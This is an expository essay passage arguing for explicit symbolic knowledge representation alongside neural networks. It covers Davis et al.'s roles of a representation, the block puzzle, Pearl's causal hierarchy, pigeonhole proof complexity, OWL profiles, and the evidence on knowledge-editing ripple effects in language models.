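# Why knowledge representation matters for AI: the case for explicit symbolic structure alongside learned models

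## What is a knowledge representation, and when is it explicit?

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how a computer system can hold information about the world in a form it can reason with. It draws on logic, linguistics, psychology and computer science. According to Hayes's encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Representation*, work in the field usually concentrates on either the notation or the content written in it. Early AI researchers assumed that information written in such a notation had to be central to any account of thinking. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, cast doubt on that assumption and now power most of the AI that people use. Researchers disagree about whether these systems still need knowledge in written, symbolic form, and the two sides often mean different things by the same words.

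### A stand-in for part of the world

A program that plans the assembly of a bicycle has to reason about wheels, chains and sprockets, none of which are inside the computer. It works on internal items that stand for them, and it can try out an order of assembly on those items before anyone picks up a spanner. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, build their definition on this. In their account a representation plays five roles:

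- It is a surrogate, a stand-in inside the reasoner that lets it work out consequences by thinking instead of acting.
- It is a set of ontological commitments, meaning a choice of the kinds of things and relations to recognise in the world.
- It is a partial theory of intelligent reasoning, covering both the conclusions a system may draw and the ones worth drawing.
- It is a medium for efficient computation, because the way a system organises information makes some conclusions cheap to reach and others expensive.
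- It is a medium of human expression, the language in which people tell a machine about the world.

Davis and colleagues add that the last role would stay useful even if machines invented their own representations, because a machine could not explain its conclusions to people who could not follow its representations.

In the same paper, inference means any way of getting new expressions from old ones, whether or not it preserves truth. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, use the word more strictly, for calculating entailments. Some statements entail another if it must be true whenever all of them are. Any comparison of a theorem prover with a neural network needs the broad sense, because the network's answers are not guaranteed to be entailments.

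A data structure is a representation only if it corresponds to things outside the computer. Davis and colleagues call this correspondence the semantics of the representation, and it constrains what the data structure can contain. For example, a graph is a set of points with links between them. As a data structure, it may have any links at all, including arrows from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If the points stand for people and each arrow means "is a parent of", that loop is impossible, because it would make A their own great-grandparent. If the arrows stand for one-way streets, the same loop is fine, even though the points and arrows are identical. A program can use the constraint on parenthood to infer facts that nobody entered. Given that A is a parent of B and B is a parent of C, it can conclude that C is not a parent of A.

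### Ana, the firm and Lisbon

Suppose that Ana works at a firm, that the firm is in Lisbon, and that people work where their firm is. In logic this comes to three statements:

```
WorksAt(Ana, Firm)
LocatedIn(Firm, Lisbon)
For all x, y, z: if WorksAt(x, y) and LocatedIn(y, z), then WorksIn(x, z)
```

To find out where Ana works, a program looks for values of x, y and z that turn the rule's two conditions into statements it already holds. The values Ana, Firm and Lisbon work, so the program can add WorksIn(Ana, Lisbon) to its store. The matching depends only on the form of the statements. If we replaced "Lisbon" with "Q7" throughout, the program would reach the corresponding conclusion about Q7 by the same steps.

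Units that work like this are symbols, discrete items that stand for something and combine with other items by rules that depend on their form. The classic account is Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. In their account, symbols are physical patterns that occur as parts of expressions, and a symbol system has processes that make new expressions from existing ones. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object.

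English can carry the same information: "Ana works at a firm in Lisbon, and people work where their firm is." A person or a language model (a neural network trained on text) can draw the same conclusion from it. But English leaves more for the reader to interpret. "In Lisbon" may describe the firm, or it may describe where Ana does the work, in which case the sentence already contains the conclusion. Most readers will also take the second half as a rule of thumb, with exceptions for people who work from home. The logical rule has no exceptions until somebody writes them in. If Ana works from home in Porto, the program will still conclude that she works in Lisbon, because its reasoning is valid but one of its premises is false.

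Logic and program code are formal languages, which have exact grammar and exact meaning. Hayes also requires a formalism for knowledge to have an inference procedure that a computer can run in reasonable time. English is informal, but both versions of Ana's case are explicit. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls knowledge explicit when it is in a medium separable from the agent that produced it and someone can read, cite and revise it directly. Examples include plain text, tables, programs, equations and knowledge graphs, which store facts as entities joined by named relations. Knowledge is implicit when it exists only in a model's parameters or temporary internal states. Psychologists often use "explicit" differently, for whatever a person can put into words. A chatbot that correctly names Ana's city meets the psychologists' definition, but its knowledge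 may still be implicit in Gao and colleagues' sense.

### How a neural network holds a fact

In the third form of Ana's case, a neural network holds information as vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than as sentences. It transforms the vectors largely by multiplying them by big tables of other numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. For a language model, the training program repeatedly has the network predict the next piece of a text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, while the network computes new vectors for each input.

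*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares such a vector to a bank of sliders, each showing how strongly some property is present. Its idealised example is a language model that receives the words "Michael Jordan plays". One component copies the "Michael" setting into the vector for "Jordan". Another detects the two names together and raises a slider for the athlete. The next multiplication turns that slider into settings for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", and a further component carries these to the last word, where the model predicts "basketball". The link from the man to the sport was in the weights, since the input never mentioned basketball.

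Suppose a network's input vector has two entries, one for Ana and one for Bruno, and its output has two, for "employed at the firm" and "plays the violin". The weights have one row per input, (2, 0) for Ana and (0, 3) for Bruno. When the text is about Ana, the input is (1, 0), and the output is 1 × (2, 0) + 0 × (0, 3) = (2, 0), a high value for "employed at the firm". In this toy network, the weight 2 stores the fact that Ana is employed at the firm. Real networks represent far more properties than they have units, so each property corresponds to a direction across many numbers, and each stored association links one direction to another through many weights.

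The weights may contain nothing that corresponds to the rule that people work where their firm is. A network could link Ana to the firm and the firm to Lisbon, and follow the two links in sequence. It could also link Ana directly to Lisbon because some training text mentioned both. It will print "Lisbon" in either case, so we cannot tell from the answer alone which links it used.

Experiments support the general picture, though the details vary between models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the weights as a switchboard between properties and locates factual recall mainly in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These are the blocks that process each word's vector separately in a transformer, the network design behind most language models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs play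 a key role in storing facts in GPT-based models, but that in models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, factual associations sit more in the attention components, which move information between words.

A more direct test is to replace a model's stored facts and see whether its answers change to match. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), researchers trained a transformer on an artificial recall task, then swapped its fact-storing MLP for one that held different facts. The transformer's answers matched the new facts with over 99% accuracy. This required several changes to the standard design, including removing the residual connections that normally carry information past each block, so the result is better evidence that a transformer can store facts in a replaceable MLP than that ordinary transformers do.

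A block of weights that engineers can remove and replace is separable, but it is not explicit, because nobody can open it and read or correct what it stores about Ana. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion about small add-on networks generated from documents. The weights of these networks are unreadable even though they come from an explicit source.

### Smith's hypothesis and McCarthy's program

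Formal notation does not guarantee a separate store of knowledge either. Brachman and Levesque show this with two small programs that report the colours of things. The first has a separate instruction for each case, printing "white" for snow, "green" for grass and "yellow" for the sky. The second has a general instruction for printing colours. It consults a list of statements that snow is white, the sky is yellow, grass is made of vegetation, vegetation is green, and a thing has the colour of what it is made of. Both programs give the same answers, including the wrong one about the sky, but only the second has what the field calls a knowledge base.

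The pair illustrates an idea that Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, named the knowledge representation hypothesis and attributed to most AI researchers of the time. It holds that any intelligent mechanical process will contain structural ingredients that outside observers naturally read as statements of what the whole process knows. However anyone reads them, these ingredients also play "a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge. "Formal" means that they act through their shape, as "Q7" did. For example, if a program seems to know that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, the hypothesis implies that some part of it both stands for that fact and leads it to answer questions about dinosaurs' habitats as it does.

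A trained network clearly meets half of this, since its weights cause its behaviour. The other half is harder to judge. Beckmann points out that the same multiplication can be read as retrieving stored associations or as detecting a pattern across many inputs, and that the two readings are mathematically equivalent. One way to separate them would be to measure what share of the total weight feeding an output comes from its single largest input. A share near 1 would suggest retrieval, and a share near 0 would suggest detection. Beckmann considers it an open empirical question whether trained networks divide neatly in this way.

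Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that knowing is necessarily representational, from a weak one, that it is possible to build a knower that works through representations. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical even of the weak one, but thought that such an influential view deserved a clear statement.

The engineering programme behind the hypothesis was by then more than twenty years old. John McCarthy presented "Programs with common sense" at Teddington, England, in November 1958, and it appeared in print in 1959. The paper proposed the advice taker, a program that people would instruct by telling it facts, which it would hold as sentences of logic. An MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky describes a system that would accept declarative sentences as well as commands. It was to be built in a new programming language for manipulating symbolic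 expressions. McCarthy considered a program to have common sense if it would work out for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew. If such a program were told that Ana had joined the firm, it would conclude that she was in Lisbon without anyone rewriting its code. McCarthy's ultimate goal, though, was a program that learns from experience as effectively as people do.

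### Three separate claims about symbols

Disputes over this programme often run three claims together, and evidence against one of them need not touch the others.

The most ambitious claim is that symbols are necessary for intelligence. This is half of Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system would prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. It concerns the organisation of the intelligent system itself, so running neural networks on digital computers, which manipulate symbols at the lowest level, does not confirm it. A generally intelligent network would refute the hypothesis if it had no symbolic organisation, but not if it had developed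 symbols during training without anyone supplying them.

A more modest claim is that symbols are useful alongside learning. Gao and colleagues defend a version of this claim that covers all explicit knowledge, including ordinary text. They regard implicit knowledge as indispensable for perception, fluent generation and fast pattern recognition, but want explicit records to be the authoritative copy that other systems can inherit. The claim could be true even if a network can be intelligent without any symbols inside it, just as a person who is good at mental arithmetic may still keep written accounts. Experiments can test it by comparing systems with and without the added structure, using similar resources.

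Explicit knowledge no longer has to be written by people. Gao and colleagues cite a family of knowledge graphs that language models built from some 50 million documents, with about 5.9 billion links between more than 900 million nodes. Cyc, a hand-built knowledge base, required a large investment and remained incomplete, which is direct evidence against writing knowledge by hand. To argue from Cyc that explicit symbols aren't useful, a critic would have to show that machine-written knowledge has the same problems.

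## How does the choice of representation limit what a system can work out?

The three statements about Ana, her firm and Lisbon mention people, firms and cities, but no dates. A program that holds only those statements can work out that Ana works in Lisbon, but not whether she worked there last year, however fast it runs, because the statements don't distinguish one year from another. Adding dates would make that question answerable, but the program would then have more statements to store and more combinations to try. So a representation can make a conclusion impossible to reach, or it can make reaching it take too much computation to be practical.

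### Circuits and diagnoses

Davis and colleagues use electronic circuits to show how much can depend on ontological commitment, the choice of what to recognise in the world. Engineers usually treat a circuit as components joined by connections that carry signals instantly, so a resistor is a single item with an input and an output. In electrodynamics, signals take time to travel, and the resistor is a stretch of material with an electromagnetic wave passing through it.

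The two descriptions give the same answers for a doorbell, but they may not for a computer. A signal travels roughly 15 centimetres along a circuit board in a nanosecond, and a 3-gigahertz processor finishes a cycle in a third of that time, so the signal travels about 5 centimetres per cycle. The component description treats every delay along a connection as zero, so an engineer cannot use it to work out whether a signal will arrive before the next cycle. The engineer can work this out from the electrodynamic description, but that requires a calculation for every point along the signal's path instead of a few equations per component.

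In medical diagnosis, the choice of representation affects which questions are natural to ask. MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections, used rules that link symptoms and test results to their likely causes. INTERNIST, a University of Pittsburgh program for internal medicine, matched the patient against descriptions of typical diseases. Rules make it natural to ask what follows from a fever, while descriptions of diseases make it natural to ask which disease the patient's findings as a whole most resemble and which of its usual signs are missing.

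INTERNIST's designers also chose to arrange diseases by organ system, under headings such as liver disease and kidney disease, and they had to decide which conditions counted as diseases. Davis and colleagues give alcoholism and chronic fatigue syndrome as contentious cases. A program whose list leaves out chronic fatigue syndrome cannot diagnose it, and at best will match patients who have it to something else.

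The notation matters much less here than the concepts. An engineer could write either description of the circuit in logic or in program code, and signals would still be instantaneous in only one of them. Every description of the natural world leaves something out, so Davis and colleagues conclude that any system that reasons broadly enough about the natural world will make mistakes, even if each step is valid.

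Some commitments also create work. One common way to represent plans treats an action as a function that turns one state of the world into another, so that a plan for having a drink is an expression such as this one, from Hayes's entry *Knowledge Representation*:

```
drink(move(mouth, pickup(cup, start-state)))
```

Picking up a cup does not move the table or change its colour. But the program represents the state after the action as a new item, and no facts carry over to it automatically, so the program needs statements that the table is still there and still brown. The frame problem is the problem of finding a compact way to say what an action leaves unchanged. Researchers have proposed many solutions, but Hayes considers none of them fully satisfactory.

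### The block of unknown colour

Block A is on block B, and B is on block C. A is green, C is blue, and nobody has recorded the colour of B. Is there a green block directly on a block that is not green?

Suppose green block A is on top of block B, which is on top of blue block C, and we don't know whether B is green. There must be a green block on top of a block that is not green, although we cannot say which pair it is. If B is green, the pair is B and C, and if B is not green, the pair is A and B. Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, set the puzzle with the blocks side by side, and Brachman and Levesque (2005) stack them. Moore lists three abilities the puzzle requires: seeing that something of a certain kind exists without knowing which thing it is, seeing that either a statement or its negation must be true, and reasoning by cases.

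Suppose now that a program has the same information as a table.

| Block | Rests on | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | green |
| B | C | |
| C | the floor | blue |

The program searches the rows for a green block that rests on a non-green one. It finds none, because both pairs include B, whose colour is missing. Many databases make a closed-world assumption, which treats anything absent from the data as false. Under that assumption B is not green, so the program reports that A is a green block on a non-green one. Its "yes" is correct, but only by luck. If asked whether a green block rests on another green block, it would answer "no", even though the facts don't determine the answer.

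The table cannot keep both possibilities open, so a system using it cannot follow each to its conclusion. Levesque and Brachman (1985) write in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that the expressive power of logic determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". A map has the same limitation as the table, because nobody can draw a river passing through one of two distant towns without showing which.

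A database table leaves much to convention. Suppose a university's table lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. A program that counts the rows and returns "two" relies on the assumptions that the two codes stand for different courses and that the list is complete. Those assumptions reduce inference to calculation, which is why databases are fast. But suppose a clerk learns that csc148 or csc149, or both, also belong to the department, and that csc373 is its only course with an odd number. A person can work out that the department has three courses, because the odd number rules out csc149 and leaves csc148 as the extra course. The table cannot hold the clerk's information, so counting its rows cannot produce that answer.

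Moore thought such problems were common in practice. A doctor may not need to decide between two diagnoses if both have the same treatment. The diagnostic programs of 1982 could handle such a case only if their programmers had anticipated it and written a special rule.

Moore concluded from this that only systems based on formal logic could deal with these issues. As a claim about notation, this no longer holds, since current language models solve the block puzzle in ordinary English. But Moore used "logic" broadly, and counted any system that can represent an either/or statement and reason by cases as using a logic, whatever its data structures. Read that way, the claim still holds, but it gives an engineer much less guidance because it doesn't favour one notation over another.

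### Two lamps and a hidden timer

A table of frequencies can be complete and still leave out something important. Imagine two lamps, X and Y. Whenever anyone looks, either both are on or both are off, and each happens half the time. Consider two ways to wire them, where U is a hidden timer that behaves like a fair coin flip, 1 means "on" and the arrow means "takes its value from":

```
Chain wiring:   X ← U    Y ← X
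Shared wiring:  X ← U    Y ← U
```

In the chain wiring, lamp X switches lamp Y. In the shared wiring, the timer switches both lamps, and neither lamp affects the other. Both wirings produce the same table of frequencies, however long someone records the lamps.

Suppose someone forces lamp X on. In the equations, this replaces X ← U with X ← 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Y is then on with probability 1 in the chain wiring, where it takes its value from X, but with probability 1/2 in the shared wiring, where it still follows the timer. The frequency table does not record this difference between the two wirings.

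A set of equations like these, with probabilities for the hidden variables, is a structural causal model. The standard notation distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. P(Y=1 | X=1) is the probability that Y is on when someone observes that X is on, and it equals 1 in both wirings. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is the probability that Y is on when someone switches X on, and it equals 1 in the chain wiring and 1/2 in the shared wiring.

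The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, the facts at one layer do not determine the facts at the layer above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for every model there is a second one that matches it on every observation but differs on the effect of some action. The proof builds this second model much as in the shared wiring example, by letting one hidden variable drive everything.

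Confusing the two layers can be dangerous. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of a population is naturally resistant to a disease. Every resistant patient who takes a drug for it survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Doctors give the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people have. As a result, about 74% of the people who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only the resistant 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

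Imagining is a separate layer because experiments also leave some questions open. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half of patients who would otherwise have died and kill the half who would otherwise have lived. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities. Yet a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second.

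### Does the theorem limit neural networks?

The lamps example shows two limits that are easy to confuse. The table of frequencies has nowhere to record which wiring is correct, and Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no amount of data, time or memory will make up for this kind of representation. A system that can represent both wirings avoids that problem, but it still has to find out which one it has.

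Neural networks can represent both. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) defined a neural causal model, which has one small network for each observed variable and random numbers in place of the hidden influences. They proved that for every structural causal model with finitely many possible values and no causal loops, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three layers. They also proved that training on observations alone is not enough to identify it. A network trained to reproduce the lamps' behaviour may learn either the chain wiring or the shared one, with the same training error either way.

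Further information can settle the matter, such as a causal diagram that shows which variables may affect which others and where hidden common causes may exist. Xia and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such a diagram to check whether the observations are enough to determine the effect of an action and, if they are, to estimate it. For the lamps, a diagram with an arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause would be enough.

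The missing information can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a description of fixed length can answer every observational question, but the description needed to answer questions about actions grows with the square of the number of variables. The gap remains even with infinite observational data, though this is a worst-case result and the gap may be smaller in everyday cases.

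The strongest reply in defence of deep learning is that modern models learn from records of interventions as well as from observations. Their training text includes reports of clinical trials, physics experiments and attempts to repair things. A report that patients died more often after researchers assigned them a drug records an intervention, even though the network only reads about it. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents that learned by imitating an expert's experiments acquired strategies for experimenting that also worked on causal structures they had not met in training. When the training data included explanations, agents could generalise almost perfectly from data in which the possible causes always occurred together.

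Agents can also run their own experiments. A coding agent intervenes on a program when it changes one line and reruns the tests. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, at the layer of doing. Pearl's warning about deep learning, which Xia and colleagues quote, applies only to systems with observational data alone and no causal model.

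This reply seems right. The theorem limits what follows from a given body of data and assumptions, so it applies to a logic program or a human scientist as much as to a network. It matters most where nobody has run the relevant experiment, as with a new economic policy. Even there, it does not rule out all causal conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that partial knowledge of the causal diagram is often enough, and that under fairly mild assumptions an algorithm can recover parts of the diagram from observations.

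### Colouring a chessboard

The representations in the examples so far did not contain the conclusion, but in other cases the conclusion is there and the only difficulty is the work needed to find it.

In 1964, McCarthy proposed a puzzle as a hard problem for automatic theorem provers. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board exactly, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? A program that represents the board as 62 separate squares can try one placement after another, but it will reach a great many dead ends before it has ruled out every possible covering. A complete chessboard, for comparison, has 12,988,816 different coverings.

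The colours of the squares make the answer obvious. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each and cannot cover the cut board.

Colour is not part of the question and does not affect how dominoes fit on the board, but it lets us stop tracking individual squares. The 62 squares can be marked as covered or uncovered in 2^62 ways, more than four quintillion. With colours, we need only count the covered squares of each colour. Every domino raises both counts by one, so they stay equal and can never reach the 32 and 30 needed to cover the board.

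The totals are a representation of the board with their own ontological commitment, and they also leave things out. If we start again with a complete board and cut out the two neighbours of one corner square, plus two squares of the corner's colour from elsewhere, 30 squares of each colour remain. The totals therefore don't rule out a covering, but none is possible because no domino can cover the stranded corner. This is obvious from the individual squares but can't be worked out from the totals alone.

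### Three pigeons and two holes

Three pigeons do not fit into two holes if each hole has room for only one. To prove this with arithmetic, let x₁₂ be 1 if pigeon 1 is in hole 2 and 0 if it is not, and so on for the other pairs. The conditions are:

```
Each pigeon is in some hole:            x₁₁ + x₁₂ ≥ 1

x₂₁ + x₂₂ ≥ 1

x₃₁ + x₃₂ ≥ 1

Each hole contains at most one pigeon:  x₁₁ + x₂₁ + x₃₁ ≤ 1

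x₁₂ + x₂₂ + x₃₂ ≤ 1
```

Adding the three lines about pigeons shows that the six numbers sum to at least 3. Adding the two lines about holes shows that the same six numbers sum to at most 2. This is a contradiction, so the arrangement is impossible. The proof is just as simple for 101 pigeons and 100 holes, where the numbers would have to sum to at least 101 and at most 100.

A program can also attempt the proof by resolution, which J. A. Robinson introduced in 1965 and many theorem provers have used since. Resolution works on statements joined by "or". From "P or Q" and "not P or R", it infers "Q or R". To prove something, the program assumes the opposite and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. The first condition becomes "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or pigeon 1 is in hole 2". The limit on each hole becomes a list of statements about pairs of pigeons, such as "pigeon 1 is not in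 hole 1 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1".

For three pigeons, resolution finds the contradiction quickly. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. No search strategy can avoid this growth, because every other proof is at least as long. A faster computer can handle only a few more pigeons.

The arithmetic states the limit on each hole in one line instead of a list of pairs, but it can derive that line from the pairs, so the comparison with resolution is still fair. For hole 1, the pairs are x₁₁ + x₂₁ ≤ 1, x₁₁ + x₃₁ ≤ 1 and x₂₁ + x₃₁ ≤ 1. Adding them shows that twice the number of pigeons in the hole is at most 3, so the number is at most 1.5. Since it is a whole number, it is at most 1. Larger cases need more steps, but the number of steps grows far more slowly than in resolution.

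In 1976 Stephen Cook showed that resolution proofs also become short when a program may introduce new symbols as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. The abbreviations add no information about pigeons, just as the colours on the chessboard made a proof short without adding any information about dominoes.

Even when the notation is fixed, the amount of computation depends on how a program uses each statement. Moore gives the rule that a person is Jewish if their mother is. A program that works backwards from the question of whether Ruth is Jewish will check her mother, then her grandmother, then her great-grandmother, and may never stop. If it works forwards from the fact that Ruth's grandmother is Jewish, it reaches Ruth in two steps. Moore thought that the theorem-proving experiments of the late 1960s failed largely because programs lacked guidance on how to use each statement, and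 that researchers were wrong to blame logic itself. As Davis and colleagues point out, a logic specifies which inferences are valid but not which are worth making. For example, a program may validly infer "A and A" from "A", and then "A and A and A".

### The price of a more expressive language

Extra vocabulary can shorten proofs, but the most expressive language is not always the best choice, because a system must cope with every question its language can express. First-order logic, which includes the rule about Ana, has phrases for "for all" and "there exists". No algorithm can decide in every case whether one first-order statement follows from others. Without those two phrases, such algorithms exist, but computer scientists strongly believe that every one of them will take an impractically long time on some questions.

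Much of the computation comes from incomplete knowledge. Brachman and Levesque (2005) illustrate this with systems of linear equations, which a standard method solves quickly. Suppose we know only that either equation A1 or equation B1 holds, either A2 or B2, and so on. With n such pairs, there are 2^n systems to solve, or about a billion for thirty pairs. The block puzzle needed two cases because it had one unknown colour, and the number can double with each further unknown.

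A surprisingly small addition to a language can have this effect. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, studied a language for descriptions such as "a person all of whose children are doctors". It has four constructions:

- AND combines several descriptions.
- ALL requires everything in a given relation, such as all of a person's children, to fit a description.
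- SOME requires at least one thing in the relation to exist.
- RESTR narrows a relation, for example from "child" to "rich child".

The program's task is subsumption, or deciding whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. For example, if the description of a surgeon includes being a doctor, then every person whose friends are all surgeons is also a person whose friends are all doctors.

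Without RESTR, a program can do this by merging the requirements that concern the same relation, then checking that each requirement in the broader description has a counterpart in the narrower one. The time this takes grows at most with the square of the length of the two descriptions.

With RESTR, the comparison no longer works. Suppose all of a person's children are rich, and all of their rich children are doctors. Then all of their children must be doctors, but this follows only from the two requirements together. RESTR also lets the language express either/or statements, although it has no word for "or". Somebody with no rich children meets the requirement that all their rich children are doctors. So everybody either has a rich child or meets the requirement, and the program may have to consider both possibilities. Brachman and Levesque showed how to translate any question about whether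 one sentence of propositional logic implies another into a question about descriptions. Comparing descriptions is therefore at least as hard as answering those questions, for which there is no known fast method.

They called this sudden change a "computational cliff". Such cliffs are hard to predict by intuition. Subsumption remains tractable when two other operators are added together to the fast language, even though both seem to extend it more than RESTR does. One expresses a minimum number, such as "at least two", and the other expresses chains of relations, such as "child of a child".

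Researchers disagree about how much these results should influence design, because they concern the worst case. Davis and colleagues argue that representations are mostly used in the average case, and that weakening a language to guarantee speed in the worst case may do more harm than good. Levesque and Brachman had already answered that nobody could say what an average case was. The disagreement is partly about the application, and both sides can be right about different ones. A mathematician with an open problem may happily wait months for a theorem prover, but a robot that must determine whether it is raining before it goes out cannot depend on a component that may never return an answer.

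Levesque and Brachman argue that giving up formal languages would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the questions and not from the symbols. English can express everything that first-order logic can, so deciding what follows from a set of English sentences is at least as hard. A language model that reads the facts in English has the same options as any other system, which are to take more steps, leave some questions unanswered, or get some of them wrong.

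### What modern ontology languages leave out

The Web Ontology Language, OWL, is a family of formal languages for defining the terms used in fields such as medicine and engineering. The World Wide Web Consortium released the second version, OWL 2, in 2009. Its main language for automated reasoning, OWL 2 DL, is expressive, and a program can always determine what follows from an ontology written in it. In the worst case, though, the time required grows faster than exponentially with the ontology's size, so the standard also defines three smaller languages, called profiles.

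| Profile | Intended use | Example of a statement it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| EL | Very large vocabularies | "A vegan eats only plants" |
| QL | Questions to large databases | "A part of a part is itself a part" |
| RL | Programs that apply rules to data | "Every person has a mother", where she may not appear in the data |

SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary with more than 300,000 concepts, largely fits within the description logic EL. Its editors can define appendicitis as an inflammation located in the appendix, and a program can then classify it as both an inflammation and a disease of the appendix. With so many concepts, a language that was slow to reason with would be of little use, and few medical definitions need the statements that EL excludes.

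None of the three profiles can express that every member of one class belongs to one of two others without specifying which, for example that every block is either green or blue. Reasoning by cases starts from such statements, so an ontology in any of these profiles could not support the solution to the block puzzle. Hayes describes the same tradeoff in older network notations, which often gave up either/or statements for speed.

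Levesque and Brachman thought no single position on this trade-off was best, and suggested that a system might use several languages, each with its own reasoning method. Their example, KRYPTON, combined a theorem prover for full first-order logic with a faster program for comparing descriptions. The theorem prover could have done both jobs, but much less efficiently. They suspected that people divide the work in a similar way, coping with only a little incompleteness in ordinary reading and handling very incomplete information only by switching into a special puzzle-solving mode.

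### Who has to find the right form?

None of these results depends on where a representation came from. Haken's theorem applies to a set of either/or statements whether a person or a program wrote them. The two totals would settle the chessboard puzzle whether a mathematician thought of them, a search program found them, or a network learned to track them in its vectors. A causal diagram may come from an expert, or partly from an algorithm that analyses data.

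So there is a good case that the form of knowledge matters, even to a system with unlimited data or very fast hardware. Whether people have to choose that form is a separate question. A person who knows the colouring argument can give it with almost no effort to a machine, which would otherwise have to find it among a vast number of possible descriptions of the board, nearly all of them useless. Only experiments on trained networks can show how often training finds useful descriptions without help.

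## What does written-down knowledge offer that knowledge in weights does not?

Knowledge in a well-chosen form can still be hard to correct, copy or check, because that also depends on where the system keeps it. A database and a language model may both give the right city for Ana's firm, but only the database has an entry for the city that someone can look up and change. Gao and colleagues claim six properties for explicit knowledge, which they think knowledge in weights lacks or has only weakly:

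- It is inspectable, because a person or a program can read it.
- It is editable, because someone can correct a single item without retraining a model.
- It is composable, because items join into longer chains of reasoning.
- It is transmissible, because it can move to another agent, a newer model or a person.
- It is verifiable, because people can test it against new data.
- It is attributable, because it can carry a note of its source.

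Most of the experiments concern editing and composing, which are hard to separate because a correction is of limited use if it does not also change the conclusions that depend on it.

### The firm moves to Porto

Suppose that Ana has a colleague, Carla, and that the firm's rule base also covers city holidays:

```
WorksAt(Ana, Firm)
WorksAt(Carla, Firm)
LocatedIn(Firm, Lisbon)
CityHoliday(Lisbon, 13 June)
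CityHoliday(Porto, 24 June)
For all x, y, z: if WorksAt(x, y) and LocatedIn(y, z), then WorksIn(x, z)
For all x, z, d: if WorksIn(x, z) and CityHoliday(z, d), then DayOff(x, d)
```

A program can conclude that both women work in Lisbon and have 13 June off. When the firm moves, someone replaces "Lisbon" with "Porto" in the third line. The program now concludes that both women work in Porto and have 24 June off. That one edit changed four conclusions, and the person who made it did not need to know what they were.

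This works only if the program doesn't keep outdated conclusions. If it saved WorksIn(Ana, Lisbon) before the move, that statement will stay in the store until something removes it, and Ana will appear to work in both cities. The program must either recompute its conclusions each time or record which facts each one depends on, so that it can withdraw a conclusion when one of those facts is removed.

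A language model has no such line to replace. An engineer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on sentences that give the new location, or use a model editor, which calculates a change to selected weights. Either can make the model answer "Porto" when asked where the firm is. But if the original training linked Ana directly to Lisbon, the edit may leave that link unchanged. Even a model that works out Ana's holiday through her firm may fail to use the new city in the next step, and answer "13 June".

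### Ripple effects and the reversal curse

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, measured how often this happened in the models of the time. Ripple effects are the further changes that an edit implies. If Lionel Messi's team changes to Inter Miami, for example, his league and country of residence should change too. The researchers took 4,000 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and used hand-written rules to generate questions about facts within two steps of each edit. Some questions asked for logical consequences, such as a new sibling's siblings. Others combined the new fact with an older one, used another name for the same person, or checked that facts the edit should not affect had stayed the same.

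They counted only edits that had worked and only questions whose underlying facts the model already had, so missing knowledge could not explain the failures. Average accuracy with three model editors was only 38% to 66%. The edits carried over well to other names for the same person. But on GPT-2, accuracy was only 17% to 38% on questions that needed a further fact about the new object, such as the league of Messi's new team. In a sample of failures with one editor, the models gave their old answer only 20% to 27% of the time. In the rest they gave no answer or a different wrong one, so the edit had often disrupted related facts without correcting them.

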